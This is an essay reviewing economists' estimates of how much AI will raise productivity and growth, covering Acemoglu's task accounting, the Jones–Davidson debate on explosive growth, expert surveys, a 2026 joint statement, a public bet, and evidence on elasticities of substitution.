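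Aghion and Bunel also compare AI with earlier technologies. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when electricity spread in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points to annual growth until firms have finished adopting it. This estimate is generous because it attributes the whole acceleration in each period to a single technology.

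### The OECD's estimates

Economists at the OECD get results between these two. *Miracle or Myth* combines the savings found in experiments with each industry's exposure to AI and likely adoption of it, then adds up the effects using a model of how industries buy from one another. Its main estimates are that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 to labour productivity growth.

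Modelling industries separately adds the drag on average growth that Baumol described. himaginary (2025), in *奇跡か伝説か*, a Japanese blog post about this research, notes that Japan's projected gain shrinks the most once the model includes uneven growth between industries and obstacles to moving workers.

In their review *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) put AI's contribution to productivity growth at 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year in the United States and up to half less in other G7 countries.

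Haskel and Corrado call the method behind most of these estimates "task accounting". They instead project AI's contribution from recent investment in software, data and other intangible assets. According to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted a talk by Haskel, their central estimate is up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

| Estimate | Extra TFP growth, points per year | Extra labour productivity growth, points per year |
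|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.05 to 0.07 | About 0.1 |
| *Miracle or Myth* | 0.25 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | 0.68 (range 0.07 to 1.24) | Not given |
| Aghion and Bunel, historical comparison | Not given | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Haskel and Corrado, United States | Not given | Up to 1.0 |

An extra percentage point of growth a year would matter a great deal to a finance ministry. But it would raise US growth only from about 2 percent to 3, below the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas treat as a reasonable baseline.

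### What the calculation leaves out

Task accounting cannot produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. If AI could do every task, every task were worth automating and labour costs fell to zero, the formula with Acemoglu's labour share would give a gain of 53.5 percent over ten years, or 4.4 percent a year. The formula leaves out the loop between output and machines that drives the models of full automation. Acemoglu's own model contains this loop, and he adds a condition to keep output finite because otherwise it "can reach infinity". A small result from his formula is therefore evidence about modest automation, but very little evidence about what would happen if AI could replace most workers.

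He is open about this. He writes that an economic singularity "cannot be completely ruled out", sees no evidence of one so far and does not address it in the paper. He also leaves out several smaller channels:

- **Automated research.** Acemoglu accepts that AI could change how science works, and mentions protein folding, but thinks large effects are unlikely within ten years. He offers little argument for this, although it is the assumption that matters most to economists who expect explosive growth.
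- **Better machines for tasks already automated.** He thinks this matters little, because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over.
- **New tasks.** AI could create kinds of work that did not exist before, as electricity and the internet did. Acemoglu thinks the gains could exceed all the savings he counts. He leaves them out because they are hard to measure, because the industry concentrates on automation and advertising, and because new tasks may require new institutions and regulation.

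Acemoglu's estimate is partly a criticism of AI companies, because one of his reasons for expecting modest gains is the industry's priorities. He believes much larger gains are possible from tools that give electricians, nurses and teachers reliable information as they work. He, David Autor and Simon Johnson develop this idea of "pro-worker" AI in a February 2026 paper described on Conversable Economist.

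Some new tasks could also raise GDP while making people worse off. Acemoglu cites an experiment on social media that implies every $53 of potential revenue comes with a $19 net loss to users. If manipulative uses of AI brought in revenue worth 2 percent of GDP, the same ratio would mean a welfare loss equivalent to 0.72 percent of consumption.

Acemoglu's calculation also omits the gains from machines improving after they take over a task. In his calculation, the labour cost of a task falls by 27 percent when AI takes it over and does not fall further. In Jones and Tonetti's model, most of the gain comes from these later improvements. Over ten years, they would make some difference even if AI never took over more than 4.6 percent of the economy.

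The experiments are also old. The writers used ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, and the programmers used a tool that ran on a version of GPT-3. Newer models can solve problems from Jones's research. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's result with one based on records of how people use Anthropic's models. Exposure is similar in both, but the time savings in the usage records are far larger, which gives a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Those records are biased, though, because people tend to give AI the tasks it is good at.

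### What Acemoglu has said since

Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu still expects a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent over ten years, with firms profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks and GDP rising by 1 to 1.5 percent. In a July 2026 essay, translated into Chinese as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (虎嗅网, 2026), Acemoglu also writes that AI will be able to fully take over less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years.

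The essay compares AI with speech recognition. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program, was 95 percent accurate in 1997, yet consumers got almost no benefit from the technology for another two decades, because of corporate takeovers, badly chosen markets and incompatible software. It is a good example of how long a working technology can take to become useful. But a dictation program did one thing, whereas the same AI model can draft a contract and debug a program, so one company's mistakes are less likely to delay all of the technology's uses.

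Acemoglu acknowledged that the models are impressive in October 2026, in posts that Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, though he suspects that AI companies are building "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". He also told Lichtenberg that for truly huge gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI", and that he doubts it is near. Economists who expect explosive growth could agree that such gains require something close to AGI. They would then disagree with him mostly about how soon such systems will exist and how quickly firms will use them.

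He also argues that AI's progress has not yet shown up in productivity statistics, a claim other economists dispute. Brynjolfsson, who co-founded an AI consulting firm, estimates that US labour productivity grew by roughly 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its ten-year average (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*). Torsten Slok, however, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation figures (Fortune, 2026). Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had agreed that the gains were not yet visible, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data.

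TFP, the measure Acemoglu forecasts, grew by only 0.8 percent in 2025. The 0.05 percentage points a year he expects AI to add would be far too small to see in such figures. A much larger effect would be easier to detect. For example, if AI added half a percentage point to TFP in a single year, that would be nearly all the gain he expects over ten years.

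## How the profession has received these models

When Nordhaus published his model of an economic singularity in 2015, he said that economists had not taken unbounded growth seriously in empirical work. Theorists knew that some parameter values send output to infinity, but they mostly treated this as a defect and chose assumptions that prevent it, as Acemoglu still did in 2024.

The subject has since become respectable. AI Frontiers points out that Acemoglu and Korinek both published their estimates through the National Bureau of Economic Research, which runs the most prestigious series of working papers in economics. The annual gap between Acemoglu's estimate and one of Korinek's scenarios is about 250-fold. (AI Frontiers puts it at 25-fold because it compares Acemoglu's gain over a whole decade with a single year of growth in Korinek's scenario.) Economists now argue about explosive growth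 in detail, though very few expect to see it soon.

### Benjamin Jones's review of Davidson

One early exchange followed Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson argued in it that AI could restore the old feedback between output and the number of researchers. Korinek was one of the economists who reviewed the report. Another was Benjamin Jones, who had worked with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones to derive conditions for a singularity. Benjamin Jones found the report balanced and clear but thought 30 percent growth very unlikely.

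Benjamin Jones's first objection was to the historical argument. Davidson had reasoned that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise, to 30 percent, has some precedent. But nobody knows early growth rates well, and the ratio is very sensitive to them. If growth was once 0.03 percent, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. On any of these figures, growth has risen by about 3 percentage points. Jones concluded that history shows growth can rise by 3 points, far less than the 27 points another tenfold rise would require.

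Davidson accepted that the ratio is fragile and said he would rely on it less. But he asked his reviewer to imagine two economists in 1600 arguing about whether growth could reach 3 percent. One objects that growth has only risen by 0.3 points so far, and that 3 percent would squeeze centuries of progress into a decade. That economist would have been wrong, and his objections are much the same as those Benjamin Jones raised. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses 30 percent growth because it sounds absurd, but it gives no reason to expect such growth.

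Benjamin Jones and Davidson also disagreed about how absurd 30 percent annual growth is. At that rate, income per head rises about 700-fold in 25 years, which Benjamin Jones rounded to a thousandfold. Average US income today is about 100 times what a person needs to survive, so he reckoned that those 25 years would require ten times the progress of all human history. Davidson replied that much early progress went into feeding more people, which income per head leaves out. By his count, ten years of 30 percent growth would take about as much progress as the last hundred years. Benjamin Jones called this a fair point.

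Most of the review was about bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones expected AI to follow the same pattern as farm machinery. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. Machines like that made food so cheap that agriculture fell from about half of GDP to a couple of percent, and further improvements now barely affect the total. Similarly, self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse. Faster travel requires new inventions, which require experiments. An AI system that needed a bigger particle collider to test its theory would have to wait a long time for the answer.

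Davidson looked for ways to raise output without much new infrastructure. If everyone consumed what people with incomes of $1 million a year consume now, average world income would be a hundred times higher. Reaching that level would take 18 years at 30 percent annual growth. AI could also supply unlimited expert advice on medicine, law and business, and guide plumbers and factory workers through their jobs in real time.

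Neither idea persuaded Benjamin Jones. Bringing poor countries up to the level of rich ones is catch-up growth, which corruption, conflict and weak property rights have held back for decades, even though the technology already exists. He thought the price of expert advice would collapse as soon as it became plentiful, and that its share of GDP would collapse too.

On this last point, Benjamin Jones and Davidson exchanged estimates of what would happen if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive. Benjamin Jones estimated that income would rise by 50 percent, while Davidson said that a standard parameter value would make output four times as large. Both estimates fit the formula that Jones and Tonetti used later, with an elasticity of substitution across tasks of about 0.37 for the 50 percent gain and two-thirds for the fourfold increase. Spread over ten years, the smaller gain amounts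 to 4 percent of extra growth a year and the larger to 15 percent.

Benjamin Jones also expected doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to fight any technology that threatened their jobs. Davidson agreed that their resistance could delay explosive growth significantly, but he didn't think it could prevent that growth permanently. He argued that a region that let AI run its economy would outgrow the others, which would either copy it or become insignificant.

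By the end, Benjamin Jones and Davidson were somewhat closer in their views. Jones wrote that 30 percent annual growth was more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than for a century, when it would multiply income by 250 billion. Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it has to last. He also adopted a distinction from Korinek's review between output for people and output that includes what AI systems and robots consume. The wider measure could keep growing at 30 percent for longer, although it would be a poor guide to how well off people are.

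### What economists forecast

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago polls a panel of prominent US economists, including Nordhaus and Acemoglu. It asked 45 of them whether AI would substantially increase the growth of income per head in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. According to a summary by Karger and colleagues, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were uncertain by how much.

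Twelve panellists added comments. Chad Syverson of Chicago expected substantial gains, though he thought official figures would probably understate them at first and overstate them later. Pete Klenow of Stanford wrote that investors in the stock market seemed to expect such gains. Acemoglu answered that the applications needed for substantial growth did not exist yet. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley worried that people might learn less, and that AI might train on junk produced by earlier AI. James Stock of Harvard limited his answer to national income including company profits, because he was less sure that personal income would rise.

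None of the twelve mentioned explosive growth. The question also left "substantial" undefined, so an economist who expected growth to rise from 2 to 2.5 percent could reasonably have agreed.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues instead asked for numerical answers in a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour. Two of the co-authors, Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, have also worked on models of explosive growth.

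Only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those on the full list, and only two came from a group of especially well-known economists. Reweighting the answers by experience and region made little difference, but it can't correct for interest in the subject. Economists willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts probably take AI more seriously than their colleagues do. If so, the profession as a whole expects even less growth than the survey's participants.

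Participants considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

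An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person is today. Economists gave the slow scenario 39 percent on average, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. They therefore thought there was a 61 percent chance of at least moderate progress, almost the same as the AI experts' 62 percent. These are the groups' median forecasts for US growth per year:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall forecast | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, overall forecast | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
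|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the last column, firms would have had 15 years by the late 2040s to use AI that outperforms people at most work. In the models of full automation, such technology could bring growth of 20 or 30 percent. The median economist accepts most of those models' premise but expects 3.5 percent, a pace the United States last sustained for a decade between 1992 and 2001.

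In their written explanations, the economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars, lower immigration and climate change to offset part of the gain. Others pointed to shortages of energy and chips and to the years it takes to build power plants. Some doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Some thought that very rapid AI progress could even reduce GDP, through war, unrest or large numbers of people leaving work.

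Their forecasts for jobs fit the weak-links argument. If AI progress is rapid, they expect care and service workers to grow from 46 to 57 percent of the labour force by 2050.

The 20% of participants with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 wrote mainly about science. They expected AI to produce breakthroughs that would outweigh all these obstacles. Some doubted that US GDP would still mean much in such a world, or that the United States would still exist.

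The medians don't show some of the more dramatic views. Under rapid AI progress, the typical economist's range for growth in the late 2040s is 1 to 7 percent, with a one-in-ten chance of growth falling on either side. The typical AI expert's range is 2.3 to 9.3 percent. Karger and colleagues also pooled the probabilities within each group, but they capped growth at 10 percent when doing so, and the AI experts' pooled forecasts reach that cap. The survey is therefore good evidence that most respondents don't expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence of how likely they think it is.

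It also shows that Acemoglu is unusually pessimistic about AI's effect on productivity. The economists expect TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year by 2030 and 1.5 percent by 2050, up from about 1.0 percent now. If AI accounts for the whole increase, it will add 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points a year, at least three times as much as Acemoglu expects.

### Where published forecasts disagree

Published forecasts vary much more than the survey answers. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points, including 0.2 from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for Europe, 1.5 from Goldman Sachs and 2.5 from the Bank for International Settlements. The other two are 18 and 30 percentage points.

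But the two high numbers are results under particular assumptions, not quite predictions. The 18 percent comes from a scenario by Korinek and Suh in which AI can do every task within 20 years. Korinek also co-wrote the paper that the 2.8 figure comes from. The 30 percent is world growth by 2035 in GATE, Epoch AI's model, on its default settings. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has written that he doesn't expect the United States to average 30 percent over the next ten years. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly even, provided that someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

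Even the economists who build these models are often more cautious than their results suggest. Most people who predict double-digit growth within a decade work in AI. Moll and Imas cite Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year.

The low estimates have a weakness too. Several share a method or a key number, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The IMF's figure comes from Acemoglu's framework, including his 23 percent for the share of exposed tasks worth automating. A study for the European Central Bank also uses the framework, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which projects 0.15 points a year, uses the 23 percent. If that number, which he took from computer vision, is too low for AI in general, all these estimates are too low.

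*Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, objects that economists study how AI will raise productivity but seldom ask what people will want the extra output for. This complaint applies to nearly all the estimates, high or low. The essay compares the 15.4 percent growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario to the quarter-century in which China went from an isolated farming society to a high-technology economy.

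Karger and colleagues found in their survey that disagreement over long-run forecasts came more from differing beliefs about AI's economic effects than from differing beliefs about AI progress. The median responses suggest that even if an economist became certain of rapid progress, instead of giving it a 14 percent chance, their growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise by only about one percentage point. These results are evidence against the view that Karger and colleagues attribute to Cunningham, that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive.

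Cunningham's explanation still fits the published estimates fairly well. Acemoglu assumes that AI will take over about 5 percent of tasks in ten years, while Korinek and Suh model a scenario in which it does all of them in 20, so they are describing very different technologies. In the survey, however, participants all had to imagine the same AI systems and still disagreed about what would happen to growth.

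### Why arguing has not helped

Forecasters have tried to settle the question by debate. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster answered 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent.

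Participants then read each other's arguments. The institute rewarded them for explaining their reasoning clearly and for predicting the other group's answers, which should have encouraged them to look for the other side's best points. By the end, the AI experts were still at 25 percent and the superforecasters had gone down to 2.5 percent, which widened the gap from fivefold to tenfold.

The institute wondered whether people had been given too many questions to consider. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing beliefs about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction. Their forecasts didn't converge either. This is only indirect evidence about the dispute among growth economists, because superforecasters are not economists and the follow-up participants disagreed about AI in general. Still, it suggests that more debate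 would not resolve the dispute.

Clancy and Besiroglu debated explosive growth in *The Great Inflection?* in 2023. Clancy, who was the sceptic, writes in a later essay for the same magazine that people are still making the same points about bottlenecks, slow adoption and the limits of intelligence. He thinks this is because the arguments on both sides are weak, so people sensibly stay close to their starting beliefs.

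Bayes' rule shows how this works:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if explosive growth were coming than if it were not. Suppose the superforecaster, who gives explosive growth a 5 percent chance, and the AI expert, who gives it 25 percent, both see evidence with a ratio of two. The superforecaster should move to 9.5 percent and the AI expert to 40 percent, which widens the gap between them from 20 percentage points to about 30. The evidence would need a ratio of more than six to bring the superforecaster up to 25 percent.

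A growth model alone is rarely enough to show how likely explosive growth is. The essay's example is the Jones and Tonetti paper, in which growth passes 20 percent under some assumptions and continues as usual under others. A reader who already knew both outcomes were possible learns little about which to expect. On this view, economists' doubts come mostly from a lifetime of evidence about how the world changes, and almost none of that evidence concerns AI.

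The author concedes that the explanation is partly circular, since an argument that changes nobody's mind is weak almost by definition. The explanation also doesn't account for why the superforecasters halved their estimate after reading the case for faster growth. But it seems right about the models. Measurements of how fast machines are taking over work would give both sides a better reason to change their minds than another simulation.

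### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, published a joint statement about AI and the economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham as its organisers.

The signatories' statement is 88 words long, by the count in The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*. They write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They mention large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards as possible results. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to steer the technology so that it complements people.

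The signatories have little else in common. The laureates include Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports nearly 2,000 names within two days, including Krugman on the political left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. Axios attributes the broad agreement to "tight and vague" wording.

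The economic claim is close to the usual definition of transformative AI, but the 16 Nobel laureates who signed the statement did not predict such a transformation. The statement uses "may" and "could" and gives no growth rate or probability, so an economist who saw a 3 percent chance of the transformation could sign as honestly as one who was nearly certain of it. Karger and colleagues had already found that economists thought at least moderate AI progress by 2030 was more likely than not, which is a stronger claim than the statement's first sentence.

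Acemoglu signed even though he still expects AI to raise TFP by only about half a percent in ten years, which shows how broad the wording is. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reports that recent advances have made Acemoglu more worried about disruption in the near term, but disruption doesn't require fast growth. Acemoglu, quoted in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, explains that he felt unable to sign the first version and helped to revise it. Above all, he agreed with the ending about steering AI to complement people, which he has advocated for more than a decade.

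Most of those who refused to sign objected to the same ending. Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, did not want to endorse policies the organisers had not yet specified, and he doubts that anyone can tell in advance whether an invention will replace workers or help them. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution wrote that he was glad no policymaker had tried to steer the development of the steam engine.

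Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, explains in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* that he found the letter's "may" and "could" too weak. He considers an economic transformation between likely and certain, though he doesn't believe AI will transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030. Like the others, he objected mainly to steering.

An economist's signature is therefore a better guide to their views on regulation than to the growth they expect. The organisers claimed little certainty. Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog, and UVA Darden (2026), the business school where Korinek teaches, called the statement one contribution to an unsettled debate. Still, a large group of leading economists now considers a transformation on this scale plausible enough to prepare for, a big change from the neglect that Nordhaus described.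 Economists who take the possibility seriously are no longer a small minority, although few in the profession expect explosive growth.

### A bet at four to one

In August 2026, a few people put a probability on fast growth. On 14 August, Moll posted on the social network X to propose a bet. MacAskill suggested terms the same day, and they soon agreed on the wording. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per head rises by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033.

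The agreed terms of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* consist of three separate wagers. MacAskill has staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. For every dollar that the fast-growth side risks, it stands to win four. If $p$ is the probability of fast growth, that side breaks even when

$$4p = 1 - p$$

so $p$ is 20 percent. MacAskill doesn't have to think that explosive growth is likely, only that its chance is above one in five. Moll has to think that it is below one in five, which is easy for someone who considers even 10 percent growth extremely unlikely by then.

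The true break-even point is probably a little higher for anyone who would keep the winnings. The payments rise with consumer prices, but an extra dollar would matter less to people in such a boom. If it were worth half as much to them, the fast-growth side would need a one-in-three chance of winning to break even. This applies less to MacAskill, since Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity that works on AI safety or related risks.

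The 20 percent figure is high compared with earlier forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 25 percent chance to growth above 15 percent, but for the world economy and by 2100, while the bettors have a little over seven years. The median economist in the 2026 survey saw only a one-in-ten chance that US growth would average more than 5.5 percent from 2025 to 2029, even under rapid AI progress, although growth in a single year can be much faster than the average.

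Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* welcomes the wager as a sign of genuine disagreement and sides with Moll. The money is not in escrow, so the winners will have to rely on the losers' reputations. Unless growth decides the bet sooner, it will end in early 2034, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033.

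## How easily machines substitute for people: what the estimates show

In Nordhaus's production model, growth keeps accelerating if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above one and fades away if it is below one. Economists have been estimating such elasticities for half a century, but their estimates can't easily settle the dispute. The models of AI and growth depend on four different elasticities, and an estimate of one is often poor evidence about the others.

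### Four elasticities

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give the example of a self-checkout machine, which can easily replace a supermarket cashier. But more checkouts won't stack the shelves, so the elasticity of substitution across tasks is low. Both facts affect how much capital the shop uses per worker when wages rise. Whether shoppers spend more or less on groceries when prices fall is a separate matter of demand.

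| What σ relates | Results that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Capital and labour, in the whole economy | Trammell and Korinek's cases in which machines replace workers imperfectly |
| Information capital and labour | Nordhaus's production model |
| One task and another | The weak-links results of Jones and Tonetti, the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, and Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from partial automation |
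| Information goods and other goods, in spending | Nordhaus's spending model, and Moll and Imas's condition that people keep buying what machines make |

Most of the evidence concerns capital and labour, while most of the recent models depend on the elasticity across tasks.

### Capital and labour in the whole economy

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, set out the equations that economists use to estimate this elasticity. In growth rates, the main one is

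$$g_{K/L} = \sigma\, g_{w/r} + (\sigma - 1)\, g_{B/A}$$

where $K/L$ is capital per worker, $w$ is the wage, $r$ is the cost of renting capital, and $B$ and $A$ are the productivity of capital and of labour, as before.

The last term causes the trouble. Nobody observes $B/A$ directly, so the same data fit many values of σ. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, gives figures for the US private sector from 1987 to 2021. Capital per worker grew by 1.7 percent a year, wages grew 0.9 percent a year faster than the cost of capital, and TFP grew by about 0.6 percent. Here is what each value of σ would then require:

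| If σ is | Capital's productivity changed each year by | Labour's productivity changed each year by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.9% | +1.6% |
| 0.75 | −1.8% | +2.3% |
| 1.5 | +1.0% | +0.3% |
| 1.9 | +0.6% | +0.6% |

If σ is below one, capital became less productive during the decades when computers improved enormously. That seems absurd, so it looks like a good argument for a σ above one. Young calculates that the productivity of capital and labor can both have risen only if σ was above 1.38.

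In the task-based model, automation can also explain a fall in $B$, even while every machine is getting better. When machines take over more tasks, firms spread their capital more thinly, so each unit adds less to output. Workers meanwhile concentrate on fewer tasks and seem to become more productive.

To determine σ, economists have to add an assumption or find a better comparison. The best-known estimate above one comes from a 2014 paper by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who compared countries. They argued that labour's share of income had fallen because investment goods had become cheaper and firms had replaced workers with capital. Both this explanation and Thomas Piketty's, that labour's share fell because the stock of capital grew, require σ to be above one. Glover and Short used similar data and estimated σ to be below one. They concluded that omitted variables had pushed the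 earlier estimate up.

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, instead built up an estimate for US manufacturing from data on individual plants. Raval (2018), in *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*, had compared plants in places with different wages and found an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 within a plant. The elasticity for manufacturing as a whole is higher because, when wages rise, goods from labour-intensive plants become more expensive and buyers switch to goods from plants that use more machinery.

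In an early version of the paper, Raval and Oberfield show that the overall elasticity is a weighted average of the elasticity within plants and the elasticity of demand. For example, if the elasticity is 0.4 within plants and 3 for demand, and demand has a weight of 8 percent, the overall elasticity is 0.6. In the published version, they estimate an overall elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7, slightly lower than in 1970.

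Oberfield and Raval point out in the 2014 version of their paper that this method has the great advantage of needing no assumption about how technology changed over time. But it covers only manufacturing. Young covers 61 private industries and estimates σ at about 0.5, but he has to assume that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital and of labour are unrelated, an assumption he calls heroic. He also tried models that force σ above one, but these fitted the data less well.

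Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average is 0.9, close to the value of one that many textbook models assume, but publication bias inflates it. If researchers reported everything they found, imprecise estimates would fall on both sides of the true value. Instead, the imprecise estimates tend to be large, which suggests that many small or negative ones were never reported. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5.

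They then gave more weight to the methods they consider best, which compare industries instead of countries and use data on the cost of capital as well as wages. This lowers the estimate to 0.3, with an upper confidence limit of 0.6. The choice of methods is partly subjective, so 0.5 is the safer number to quote. Jones and Tonetti cite this meta-analysis for 0.3, and Young cites it for 0.5.

Young also reports a narrower survey by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, who reviewed 2,419 estimates for the United States and considered values of σ from 0.45 to 0.87 plausible. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that σ has been below one for capital as a whole. If so, cheaper capital alone should have raised labour's share of income. The share fell, so something else must have lowered it, such as machines taking over tasks, offshoring or weaker competition between firms.

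### Information capital

Nordhaus's production model requires a σ above one only for information capital, and the evidence on this is more favourable to him. Jerbashian (2024), in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, estimates the elasticity of substitution with labour in nine euro-area countries between 1996 and 2020. It is 1.19 for computers, communications equipment and intellectual property such as software and research, and 0.75 for all other capital, mainly buildings and ordinary machines.

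The US figure for the first kind is 1.71, but it comes from only 24 annual observations and changes with the starting values of the calculation. Even the European result is odd, because it implies that the productivity of computers and communications equipment doubled every year while that of intellectual property fell by about a tenth every year. Jerbashian admits that the fall is hard to explain.

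The same data can also give an elasticity between labour and all capital above or below one. Jerbashian gets a value below one by treating capital as a single input, and about 1.37 for the late 1990s by calculating it from the separate kinds of capital. Some of the disagreement between published estimates may therefore come from how economists group machines.

How capital is grouped also affects an argument by Jones and Tonetti, who take the falling income share of computers as a sign of an elasticity below one. Jerbashian's US data show a similar fall for computers and communications equipment, from 2.9 percent of income in 1997 to 1.3 percent in 2020. But the share of intellectual property rose from 6.6 to 8.6 percent, so the combined share rose slightly, from 9.5 to 9.9 percent. Hardware alone looks like a complement to everything else, but hardware and software together look roughly neutral.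 Jerbashian also describes a study of South Korean firms by Aum and Shin, which similarly found that software substitutes for labour and computer equipment complements it. AI is both software and hardware, so either comparison could be the relevant one.

Even if σ is above one, its exact value strongly affects how soon growth could accelerate. In Jerbashian's nine countries, information capital earns about 9 percent as much as labour. If effective information capital per worker grew by a steady 15 percent a year, this capital would earn four times as much as labour after about 170 years with σ at 1.19, or about 65 years with σ at 1.71. Growth passed 20 percent at roughly that fourfold ratio in Nordhaus's simulation.

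Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, made the most direct attempt so far to estimate an elasticity for AI itself. In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, they treat AI as a separate kind of capital and estimate its elasticity of substitution with a bundle of skilled labour and equipment at 0.89. They conclude that the data give little support to the idea that AI is broadly replacing skilled workers.

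The 0.89 estimate is weak evidence about AI because it mostly describes ordinary computers. AI chips have too short a history for this kind of estimate, so Luduvice and Pinheiro used investment in computers and peripherals as a stand-in. The estimate is also close to one. At 0.89, doubling AI capital relative to the bundle would lower AI capital's relative income by only 8 percent.

### One task and another

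The elasticity across tasks matters most to the weak-links argument and has the thinnest evidence. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which they trace to a 2019 estimate by Anders Humlum for three broad groups of occupations. They also cite a 2019 estimate by Burstein, Morales and Vogel, also based on occupations, that is above one. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so both figures are only proxies for the elasticity across tasks. Part of the difference between them may come from how finely each study divides the workforce, since a bookkeeper can replace a payroll clerk more easily than office staff can replace builders.

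Jones and Tonetti approach the question indirectly. They argue that the elasticity between capital and labour must be higher than the elasticity across tasks, because when capital gets cheaper, firms both use more of it in the tasks that machines already do and give machines new tasks.

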